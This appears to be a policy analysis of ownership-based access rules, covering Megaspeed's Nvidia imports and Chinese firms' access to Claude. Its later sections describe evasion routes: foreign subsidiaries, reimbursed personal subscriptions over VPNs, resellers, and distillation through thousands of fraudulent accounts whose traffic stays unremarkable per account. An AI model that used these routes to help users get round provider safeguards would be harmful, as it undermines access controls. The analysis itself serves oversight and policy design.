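A company can depend heavily on someone who holds none of its shares, such as a lender, a dominant customer or a party with a contractual right to choose its directors. If Longshan sold its whole stake in Brightquay but then financed the company and bought most of its work, a provider that only counted shares would find no reason to object.

The largest public example, from the chip trade, is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. After its Chinese owner sold the company, Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Its only registered shareholder is a Singapore company, but an Alibaba subsidiary was behind some of its largest recorded deals.

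### Megaspeed's owner and its money

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In 2023, 7Road sold the Singapore business to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Thairath Online. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, controlled that company and ran Megaspeed from March to November.

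A new Singapore company, Swiftdata, then took over all of Megaspeed's shares. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, owns Swiftdata and is the sole director of both companies. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm, whose co-founder said he had worked there for more than four years and had never heard of Swiftdata (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*).

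Nearly all the money behind Megaspeed's growth came from its creditors, whom a share register does not list. According to Liang, Megaspeed had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million in 2023, which left about $10 million for its owner. A year later, both figures were almost $3 billion. Megaspeed also lost $20 million in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), enough to erase the owner's $10 million unless someone put in new capital.

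One of them was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. On 18 June 2024 Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as security, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Speedmatrix also pledged equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex under an agreement dated 18 June, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). That pledge was still active in November 2026.

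Accounts differ on whether Apex was lending money or paying for a service. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases by sending billions of dollars through Apex. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the $474 million was a deposit on rented computing power, the kind of deposit companies like Megaspeed usually want before they buy chips. Either way, Alibaba's money arrived before the chips did, and Apex had a claim on the Malaysian business if Speedmatrix broke its obligations.

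That falls well short of showing that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed. A pledge normally lets a creditor take over assets only after a default. Large customers are also common in this business. Microsoft provided 62% of the 2024 revenue of CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and few people would conclude that Microsoft runs it. No public document shows that Apex chose Megaspeed's directors or decided whom Megaspeed could serve.

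### The hardware and the allegations

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 units, between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs data cited by Thairath Online. Internal records seen by Reuters list $13.3 billion in contracts and other transactions in 2024 and 2025. Two entries from March 2025 are for refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion involving Apex. The $13.3 billion total includes overlapping deals, and Reuters could not establish which ones went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

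Chinese companies are suspected of using the chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres, a practice that US rules did not fully cover until recently. Megaspeed is separately suspected of sending some of the chips on to China, which would be illegal. In September 2024, US inspectors found Nvidia hardware still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. This worried them because some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere. As of October 2025, officials had no conclusive evidence that this had happened, according to The New York Times. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. The internal records show no hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

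Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and has announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers. China denies that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted chips, and as of mid-November 2026 no authority had found that the company broke the rules, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026).

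### What a 50% test would have returned

Nvidia checked Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its owner was based outside China and had "no China shareholders". This conclusion matches the public register. According to The New York Times, the purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary.

A provider applying a 50% rule like Anthropic's would have got different answers at different times:

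| Period | Recorded owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 7Road, China | Refused |
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Limited, British Virgin Islands | Served if only companies count, probably refused if people count too |
| Since November 2023 | Swiftdata, Singapore, which belongs to Tan | Served, unless the rule counts where Tan lives |

All the reported chip imports fall in the last period. The test would therefore have blocked Megaspeed when it was a small gaming offshoot, but not once it was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips.

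The rule's definitions of a Chinese owner and of a headquarters could have changed that result. Business records and a social media account place Tan in Shanghai, so Megaspeed would have failed a rule that classifies owners by residence but passed one that classifies them by citizenship. A human resources manager also told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and seldom came to Singapore. If the rule defined headquarters as the place where senior managers work, Megaspeed itself might have counted as Chinese.

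But neither detail has anything to do with Alibaba. If Tan and the other managers had lived in Singapore, the provider would have served Megaspeed under either wording, and Alibaba's money would have been just as important to the company.

The register may also be incomplete. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, reported that Megaspeed has a web of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. If a Chinese owner were behind Swiftdata, this would be a case of hidden ownership, and a 50% test would work once someone found the owner, but if the register is right, the test would not catch it.

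### Blacklisting without proof of ownership

On 23 November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. The notice covered seven companies, including Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex, and officials will deny licence applications by default. The government cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). So the department did not have to establish who owned or controlled Megaspeed, or that any chip had reached China. Alibaba calls Apex's listing an error, says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and plans to challenge the decision.

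This is a flexible way to deal with a company like Megaspeed, but it was slow. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the following month. The public listing came 17 months later, after heavy political pressure. Nvidia's decision to stop selling shows that a supplier can act on other warning signs even when an ownership check finds no problem. Four months after that decision, Nvidia was still telling reporters that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion.

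Chris McGuire questioned whether the notice was worded broadly enough to block AI chips made outside the United States. Commerce officials replied that existing rules covered those chips. A separate rule from the same month addresses remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

### Aivres and Sophgo

Most of Megaspeed's advanced chips came through Aivres, a California server maker. The business-data firm WireScreen identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. Nvidia could not sell to Inspur without a licence, but legal experts told The New York Times that Nvidia could sell freely to Aivres, a separate American company that was not on the list. The six largest Aivres orders in Megaspeed's records total about $2.5 billion, though some may never have gone ahead.

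If Aivres is a majority-owned subsidiary of Inspur, a 50% rule would have covered it. A compliance officer could have applied the rule using only a commercial database, without judging who really directed the company. However, Reuters refers only to "ownership ties" with Inspur, which could mean a minority stake, and the rule would not cover that. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

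Whether a rule covers a sale depends on the rule's legal reach as well as its ownership threshold. Nvidia and Aivres are both in California, and a sale between them is not normally an export, so an export blacklist might not cover it even if the government extended the list to subsidiaries. A provider's contract rule is not limited to exports.

**The same shipments thus passed through one company that a 50% rule would probably have caught, Aivres, and one that it would have cleared, Megaspeed.**

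A third case involves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that government officials estimated Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies.

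In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List, along with related companies and the Singapore firm PowerAir. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cited their work on advanced chips for China and a risk of diversion to Huawei, but no Huawei shareholding.

The result of an ownership test here depends on whose ownership counts. TSMC could legally make many kinds of chips for Chinese customers, so its main concern was whether a customer belonged to a blacklisted company. Huawei was not known to own any of Sophgo, so a 50% test based on the blacklist would have cleared Sophgo. Anthropic's broader test would have excluded Sophgo simply for being Chinese, but it would not have excluded an independent Singapore firm that placed the same order.

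The Commerce Department's remedy was a rule that did not involve shares. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved designer ordered it or it meets certain technical limits. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the rule along with the Sophgo listing.

### Contracts in place of shares

Many Chinese corporate groups control some of their companies through contracts instead of shares, usually for reasons unrelated to US restrictions. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in fields such as internet services, so founders who wanted to raise money from foreign investors used the variable interest entity (VIE), a company that another company controls by contract without owning its shares. The term comes from American accounting rules.

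In a typical case, foreign investors buy shares in a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, which owns a subsidiary in China. A separate Chinese company, owned by the founders or senior managers, holds the licences the business needs. Under a set of contracts, that company passes its profits to the subsidiary, and its shareholders give the subsidiary their voting rights and an option to buy their shares. The parent includes the licensed company in its accounts as if it owned it, although it has no registered stake in the company.

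The contracts give weaker control than shares do. Alibaba once controlled its payment business, Alipay, partly through such contracts. In 2011 it ended them, which left Alipay under a company that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, controlled. Yahoo, one of Alibaba's largest shareholders, said it learned of this only afterwards.

VIEs cause problems for a rule that uses the phrase "owned by", whether a provider traces ownership up from a subsidiary or down from a parent. Suppose a Chinese group's VIE held all the shares of a software company in Dubai. Tracing the shares up one level at a time would lead a provider to the VIE and then to the founders as individuals, but not to the listed parent that takes the profits. Anthropic's 2025 wording would still cover the Dubai company, because the VIE is itself a company headquartered in China. A blacklist extended to majority-owned subsidiaries would miss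 the Dubai company if it named only the parent, because the parent doesn't own the VIE's shares.

Investors outside China hold a large share of the group's parent company, Alibaba, so it might count as less than half Chinese-owned under a rule based only on shareholders' nationality. Shareholdings are also a poor guide to who runs Alibaba, because a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors, regardless of the size of the partnership's stake. A test based on where a company has its headquarters avoids this problem.

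Companies outside China could use such contracts too. If Brightquay's founders owned every share but had signed over their votes and profits to Longshan, Longshan's stake would be zero under a 50% test, and only a control test would cover Brightquay.

### The EU and UK tests

European sanctions law combines an ownership threshold with a control test. Under EU guidance, a sanctioned person owns a company by holding 50% or more of it. The guidance also lists signs of control, which include:

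- the power to appoint or remove most of the directors;
- a dominant influence over the company under an agreement or its founding documents;
- the same power in practice through a front company;
- the right to use all or part of its assets;
- running it as part of one group with combined accounts;
- guaranteeing its debts.

If any of these applies, authorities presume control, but the company can try to prove otherwise. The list covers VIEs well because the parent has to consolidate their accounts. It works less well for Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Apex, because a literal reading of the right to use assets could make any large tenant a controller.

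Under the UK's Russia sanctions regulations, a person meets the ownership test by holding more than 50% of a company's shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of its board. A broader condition covers anyone who could reasonably expect to get their way in the company's affairs, in most cases or in significant respects, by any means. This could include a lender, a relative, or a customer who provides all of the company's income. This breadth makes the rule hard to evade in theory, but businesses cannot always tell whether it applies.

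### Does an official control every company in the country?

The English courts faced this problem in *Mints v National Bank Trust*. National Bank Trust, a Russian bank about 99% owned by Russia's central bank, was suing the businessman Boris Mints and others over an alleged fraud worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The UK had sanctioned President Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, but not National Bank Trust. The defendants argued that the case should stop because Putin and Nabiullina controlled the bank.

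In October 2023 the Court of Appeal let the case continue for other reasons, but said it would have found that they controlled the bank. The regulations cover control "by whatever means", and the judges saw no reason to exclude power from political office. The judges recognised the awkward consequence that Putin might control every company in Russia, without any of those companies needing to appear on a list. They said that if this was absurd, the government would have to change the wording.

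A month later, a High Court judge took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*. Litasco, a Swiss trading company that was part of the Russian oil group Lukoil, was suing over an unpaid debt. The judge accepted that Putin could probably seize control of Lukoil if he wanted to, but thought the regulations were about existing influence over a company, and found no evidence that Putin was directing Litasco's affairs. The Foreign Office then issued guidance that an official is not presumed to control a private company merely because it is based in the official's country.

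These rulings expose a difficulty in Anthropic's position. Anthropic justified its 2025 rule by arguing that Chinese law *can* force companies to cooperate, which is an argument about power that officials might use in future. That is close to the Court of Appeal's reading, and it supports refusing every company in China. Outside China the argument has no obvious limit, since officials could also put pressure on a Singapore founder whose parents live in Shanghai. A narrower rule that requires existing influence is easier to apply fairly, but it may clear a company until officials in Beijing first put pressure on it.

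Anthropic's use of headquarters and shareholdings is a rough compromise. Anthropic assumes that officials can direct companies in certain places, and looks for a formal link to those places. A provider that adds a control test without defining control has to decide again whether unused power over a company counts as control.

### Debt and contracts in US tax law

The US clean-energy tax law of 2025 uses numbers to reduce some of this uncertainty. Besides its 25% and 40% ownership thresholds, it denies credits to a company if certain foreign entities hold at least 15% of the company's debt, or if one of them can directly appoint a director or senior executive. It also covers some payments under contracts that give such an entity "effective control" over production.

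The debt threshold is the most relevant to Megaspeed. Apex's $474 million was roughly 16% of Megaspeed's liabilities at the end of 2024, so it would just have crossed the threshold if all of it was still outstanding and counted as debt. Apex's share would be higher if some of the other liabilities were not debt, but it could be zero if a customer deposit does not count as debt. A rule meant to cover cases like this should therefore include large advance payments as well as loans, since the parties choose what to call them.

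A debt test would also exclude many harmless companies. Chinese state banks lend to power companies, ports and telephone networks across Africa and Asia, and a 15% threshold would cover some of these borrowers even if the bank had no say beyond ordinary loan terms. Lenders also change, and small private companies rarely disclose theirs.

The contract rule covers influence through technology. Ford owns its battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, outright but uses technology licensed from the Chinese battery maker CATL, an arrangement that several Republican members of Congress opposed. Under the tax law, a licence can amount to effective control if, for example, it lets the Chinese company direct how the plant operates or choose its suppliers. Applying this rule requires reading the contract. Congress can impose that review on a factory claiming large tax credits, but an AI provider could not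 review the contracts of every software company that wants an API account.

| Control test | What it adds to a 50% rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of signs | VIEs, appointment rights, guarantees | Some signs also fit ordinary customers |
| UK general condition | Informal influence of any kind | No clear limit, as the court cases show |
| US debt line | Companies that depend on a restricted lender | Misses deposits, catches ordinary borrowers |
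| US contract rule | Control through licences and operating agreements | Someone has to read the contract |

The EU approach is probably the best starting point for a model provider, because it specifies the relevant facts and lets the customer respond. A provider could keep 50% ownership as the automatic threshold and review large customers if a restricted group supplies most of their funding or revenue, holds security over their shares, or can appoint their directors. The pledge of Speedmatrix's shares would have triggered a review of Megaspeed, and Apex's payments might have triggered one as well. Ordinary borrowers and suppliers could clear themselves by showing the relevant contracts.

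Reviewers would still have to use judgement, and two of them might disagree about Megaspeed. But if the list were published, an honest customer could at least learn what counts as control. At present, if Brightquay's founders bought out Longshan with a loan from Longshan, they could not learn from Anthropic's 2025 announcement whether the loan amounted to control.

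## Access that does not come through an owned company

In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, the Financial Times reported that several were still using it. Some had accounts through foreign subsidiaries, which ownership rules are designed to cover. Others used employees' personal subscriptions. Anthropic has separately accused Chinese AI laboratories of using tens of thousands of fake accounts. With a personal or fake account, the provider has no real corporate customer whose ownership it could trace, so better ownership registers or a lower ownership threshold would not help.

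### Ant, ByteDance and the cloud route

Ant Financial, the Chinese company behind Alipay, gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they used through an internal network connected to the company's Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

Anthropic's 2025 rule covers Ant's Singapore subsidiary, because Ant has its headquarters in China and the words "directly or indirectly" were meant to include such subsidiaries. A location test would have let it in, so the ownership test was the right one, but Anthropic failed to apply it. Asking about the ultimate parent at sign-up would probably have been enough to exclude the subsidiary.

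Other Chinese companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries that rented cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic's rule applies to cloud customers too, so an ownership test can catch these companies. But the cloud company signs up the customer and holds most of the information about it. If Microsoft does not ask who owns a customer, or asks and does not tell Anthropic, the rule has no effect on that sale.

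This year ByteDance began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, rather than supplying Claude to its staff, five employees told the newspaper. The engineers connected through virtual private networks (VPNs).

An ownership test cannot catch this because each customer is an individual paying for a subscription, rather than a company with owners. ByteDance's part in the arrangement appears only in its own expense records, which Anthropic never sees. Any engineers in China were still breaking Anthropic's location rule, but a ByteDance engineer living in Singapore would have met it. Only the ban on staff of excluded companies, which Sputnik reported in November 2026, would cover that engineer, and Anthropic does not ask subscribers where they work.

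None of these practices broke US or Chinese law, according to Free Press Journal, although all of them breached Anthropic's terms.

How much ByteDance gained depends on what it wanted Claude for. Personal subscriptions can help thousands of engineers write code. They are much less suitable for building Claude into an app with millions of users, which normally requires a business account that won't be suddenly cut off. An ownership rule can therefore still make it harder for a Chinese company to build products on Claude, which was one of Anthropic's worries in 2025, but it does little to address Chris McGuire's worry that Chinese programmers will work faster.

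The number of business accounts Anthropic closes will overstate how much access the rule prevents. If Anthropic shut down Ant's corporate accounts, some of Ant's engineers could presumably take out personal subscriptions, as ByteDance's engineers did.

### What Anthropic did about it

Anthropic responded by looking harder for users in China. It monitored accounts for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, according to the Financial Times. It also targeted resellers, which pass on access to Claude under other names. Anthropic said it works with partners to find and ban accounts that break its policies. It also said it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries.

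These measures mostly enforce the location rule. A time zone setting might reveal an Ant employee in Hangzhou or a ByteDance engineer in Beijing, but an Ant employee in Singapore would have the same setting as everyone else there. To find that employee, Anthropic would still have to learn who owns the Singapore entity.

An earlier measure came closer to testing whom a user works for. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called the code an experiment from March, meant to stop account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it.

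After those reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code. If Alibaba enforces the ban, the ban may keep more of its programmers off Claude than Anthropic's ownership rule does, because Alibaba knows who they are and can discipline them.

### The distillation campaigns

The only large figures on Chinese companies' use of Claude concern distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

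A larger accusation followed in a 10 June letter from Anthropic to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

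| Accused company | Exchanges | How Anthropic said it made the link |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted MiniMax's product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Not given in Freifeld's report on the letter |

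For the three February cases, Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and for some of them other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because it has not published the underlying records.

The MiniMax case is the most detailed. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, MiniMax cared a great deal about having the newest model, which supports the view that access to frontier models is worth restricting.

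The four totals are a poor measure of how much each company learned. DeepSeek's exchanges made up only about 1% of the February total, but in some of them DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. One such answer may be more useful for training than several ordinary ones. The operators linked to Alibaba concentrated on software engineering and on tasks that a model carries out with little supervision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

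The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A person using Claude for work could easily send that many, so a provider examining one account at a time might see nothing odd. Anthropic says the evidence is in the pattern across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at the same skill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared separating such traffic from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

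An ownership test would not have found these campaigns either, because it traces owners upwards from the customer's name. Brightquay conceals its owner, but it is a real company, linked to Longshan by a chain of shareholdings. A fake account gives a false name, so even a complete and accurate register of the world's companies would not link that name to Alibaba.

Anthropic found the accounts through their activity and inferred from it who was probably behind them. Its ownership rule was of modest use because, although the accounts broke Anthropic's regional restrictions, they were also fraudulent, so it would have had grounds to close them without any rule on ownership.

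OpenAI's experience is harder to classify. In February it told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models and those of other American laboratories by "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI also suspended Alibaba-linked users in June, but The Next Web's report on the suspension gives no count of accounts or exchanges. OpenAI sells lawfully to Alibaba's Singapore arm, so some of the suspended users may have signed up openly, and an ownership test would have stopped them.

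OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about suspected distillation since at least April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This can help one provider recognise an operator that another has already banned, even if the operator uses a different name.

### How far to trust the figures

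Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. In its letter to the senators, Anthropic asked for penalties on companies that distil American models and restated its support for chip export controls. It was also preparing to list its shares, and cheap imitations of Claude are a risk to its business. But a company about to sell shares has little to gain from inventing a story that outsiders ran almost 25,000 fake accounts on its service for six weeks. The totals could still be somewhat wrong, for instance if some accounts belonged to unrelated users.

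By Anthropic's own dates, the Alibaba campaign began on 22 April, a day before the White House published its memo warning about distillation. Anthropic's claim that the campaign took place after the warning, and so in defiance of it, is therefore not quite accurate, although most of the campaign did follow the memo.

That memo, signed by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It named no companies and gave no totals. It promised to share information with American AI companies, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, conceded that the public debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public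 record did not show how much any particular laboratory depended on distillation.

In September, a joint report by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

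This is the best support from outside the industry for Anthropic's claims. It may not be independent, because the government had been exchanging information with the providers and may have relied partly on what they supplied. The agencies' phrase "millions of exchanges" also covers too wide a range of numbers to confirm Anthropic's totals.

In a further account published the same month, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by seven laboratories based in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the radio station WDEZ reported. The Alibaba-linked campaign was still the largest. This account covers December 2025 to August 2026, so it may include some of the campaigns announced in February, and adding its figures to February's could count the same exchanges twice.

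According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one of the distillation cases involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Timing, rather than the restrictions, explains at least part of this. The Alibaba campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Fable 5 was then unavailable for most of June.

### What the accused companies and China say

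Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's accusation, according to The Next Web. It also did not respond to a request from Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper that was sympathetic to the company.

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations more firmly. After the White House memo, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry. The embassy in Washington said China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. Later in the year, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

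Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar argument in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). He said distillation is widely used and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder to hold back Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's specific charge is that the operators used fraudulent accounts to get outputs it had refused to sell them. Distillation is common, and Anthropic itself says that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but this does not answer the charge. Alibaba could rebut it by showing that the accounts were not its own, and Anthropic could strengthen it by letting an outside investigator examine the records, though neither seems to have done so.

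Congress may still use ownership at a later stage. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would have the government identify the companies behind such campaigns and decide whether to put them, along with certain majority-owned affiliates, on the Entity List. Investigators would first have to establish who ran the accounts, and an ownership threshold would then extend the penalty to that company's subsidiaries. This order is sensible for fraud cases because it uses shareholdings only once the parent company is known.

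### Which routes an ownership test can catch

| Route | Apparent customer | Can an ownership test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ant's corporate accounts | An Ant entity in Singapore | Yes, if Anthropic asks who owns it |
| Foreign subsidiaries on Azure | A company outside China | Yes, if Microsoft or Anthropic checks |
| ByteDance's reimbursed subscriptions | A private person | No, there is no company to test |
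| Fake accounts used for distillation | A false identity | No, the name does not lead to the real user |

None of these reports describes a hidden subsidiary like Brightquay. Such subsidiaries may be rare among Claude's customers because a personal subscription or a fake account is easier to set up. Or they may be common but hide their ownership well enough that neither Anthropic nor journalists have noticed them.

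Anthropic counted the distillation exchanges because it was investigating the fake accounts behind them, so its figures are not evidence that most Chinese access comes through such accounts. The Financial Times reported how Ant and ByteDance used Claude, but summaries of its findings give no number of users, subscriptions or exchanges for either company.

The missing numbers could be large. If a Chinese-owned subsidiary had 1,000 engineers who each sent Claude 100 requests every working day, they would produce 25 million exchanges in 250 working days, nearly as many as the whole Alibaba campaign. All of these would come from a single customer, and nothing about its traffic would be unusual.

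The share of access that the ownership rule stops depends almost entirely on how many exchanges the subsidiaries that Anthropic turned away would have sent, which is unknown. The campaigns announced in February and June add up to about 45 million exchanges, and an ownership test would not have prevented any of them. The rule stopped a tenth of the combined total if the subsidiaries would have sent another 5 million, and nine-tenths if they would have sent 405 million. Both figures are invented, but the public record does not rule out either.

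The only indication Anthropic has published is an executive's 2025 estimate of the effect on revenue, which suggests that a good deal of business came from companies the rule excludes. But that estimate was a forecast, made before anyone could know how many of those companies would leave, stay unnoticed or return by another route. EconoTimes reported that, as of 12 November 2026, Anthropic had given no total for identity checks or account closures. A more useful figure would be the number of business accounts Anthropic had refused or closed because of their owners, and how much the closed accounts had been using Claude.

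## Enforcing the rule and counting its costs

Anthropic can refuse a customer or close its account, but it cannot fine anyone. A government that wrote the same ownership threshold into law could fine a provider for serving a covered company, even if the provider did not know who owned it. The threat of a fine gives sellers a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but a provider that enforces only its own terms does not face that threat and needs another reason to check.

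### Enforcing a rule by contract

Threatening to close an account over a false declaration of ownership works well on companies that depend on the account and plan to keep it. Brightquay has less to lose, because if Anthropic caught it lying, it would go without Claude only until Longshan set up another company to apply. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract but would struggle to show a loss, because Brightquay paid its bills. The lie might also amount to fraud, though a prosecutor would have to take up the case and then reach people in Shenzhen.

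A model provider could require Amazon or Microsoft to ask their cloud customers who their ultimate parent is and pass on the answer. If they failed to ask a covered customer, they would have to hand over whatever they earned from that customer, which would work much like a fine. But Anthropic also rents computing power from large cloud companies, so it may not be able to insist on these terms.

### Why strict liability makes sellers check

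Under strict liability, a regulator can fine a seller for a forbidden sale without proving that the seller knew it was forbidden. OFAC enforces US sanctions this way in civil cases, while criminal cases require proof that the seller broke the rules wilfully. The size of a civil penalty still depends partly on what the seller knew, how good its checks were, and whether it reported itself.

A company that sells online to huge numbers of customers may have to pay for an honest mistake, as Apple did. In November 2019 it agreed to pay $466,912 for hosting apps from SIS, a Slovenian software company on OFAC's list. Apple screened its developers, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. It also missed SIS's majority owner, whom OFAC had listed too, because Apple had recorded him as an account administrator and screened only people recorded as developers.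 OFAC did not treat the case as egregious, and the sum was trivial for Apple.

A bank is usually better off asking who owns its customers, because under strict liability OFAC can punish it even if it didn't know. If OFAC could punish only sellers who knew, a bank could protect itself by not asking.

Nobody will fine Anthropic for overlooking Brightquay, and in the meantime Anthropic keeps Brightquay's fees. It has other reasons to check, though. It wants to stop distillation, and it would be embarrassed if a newspaper found a large Chinese group among its customers after it had publicly ruled such groups out. Since it has been preparing to list its shares, investors might also sue if its statements about whom it serves were misleading. But embarrassment and lawsuits both depend on outsiders finding out. ByteDance's payments for its engineers' subscriptions became public because five employees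 talked to a reporter.

A provider could partly replace the threat of a fine by paying an outside auditor to investigate a random sample of its business customers each year and publishing how many covered companies the auditor found. This would expose poor checking, though it would not punish anyone directly.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule is the closest thing to a government trial of Anthropic's rule. It made sellers in every industry responsible for applying a 50% ownership test when they exported goods, software or technology. It did not settle whether answering a prompt counts as an export.

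Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed it too. A listed company could therefore keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary, whether in China or newly set up abroad. Kharon (2025), a firm that sells screening data, found in tender documents that a subsidiary of the Chinese server company Inspur was still receiving chipmaking equipment from firms in California, Germany and the UK in summer 2024, more than a year after BIS listed Inspur.

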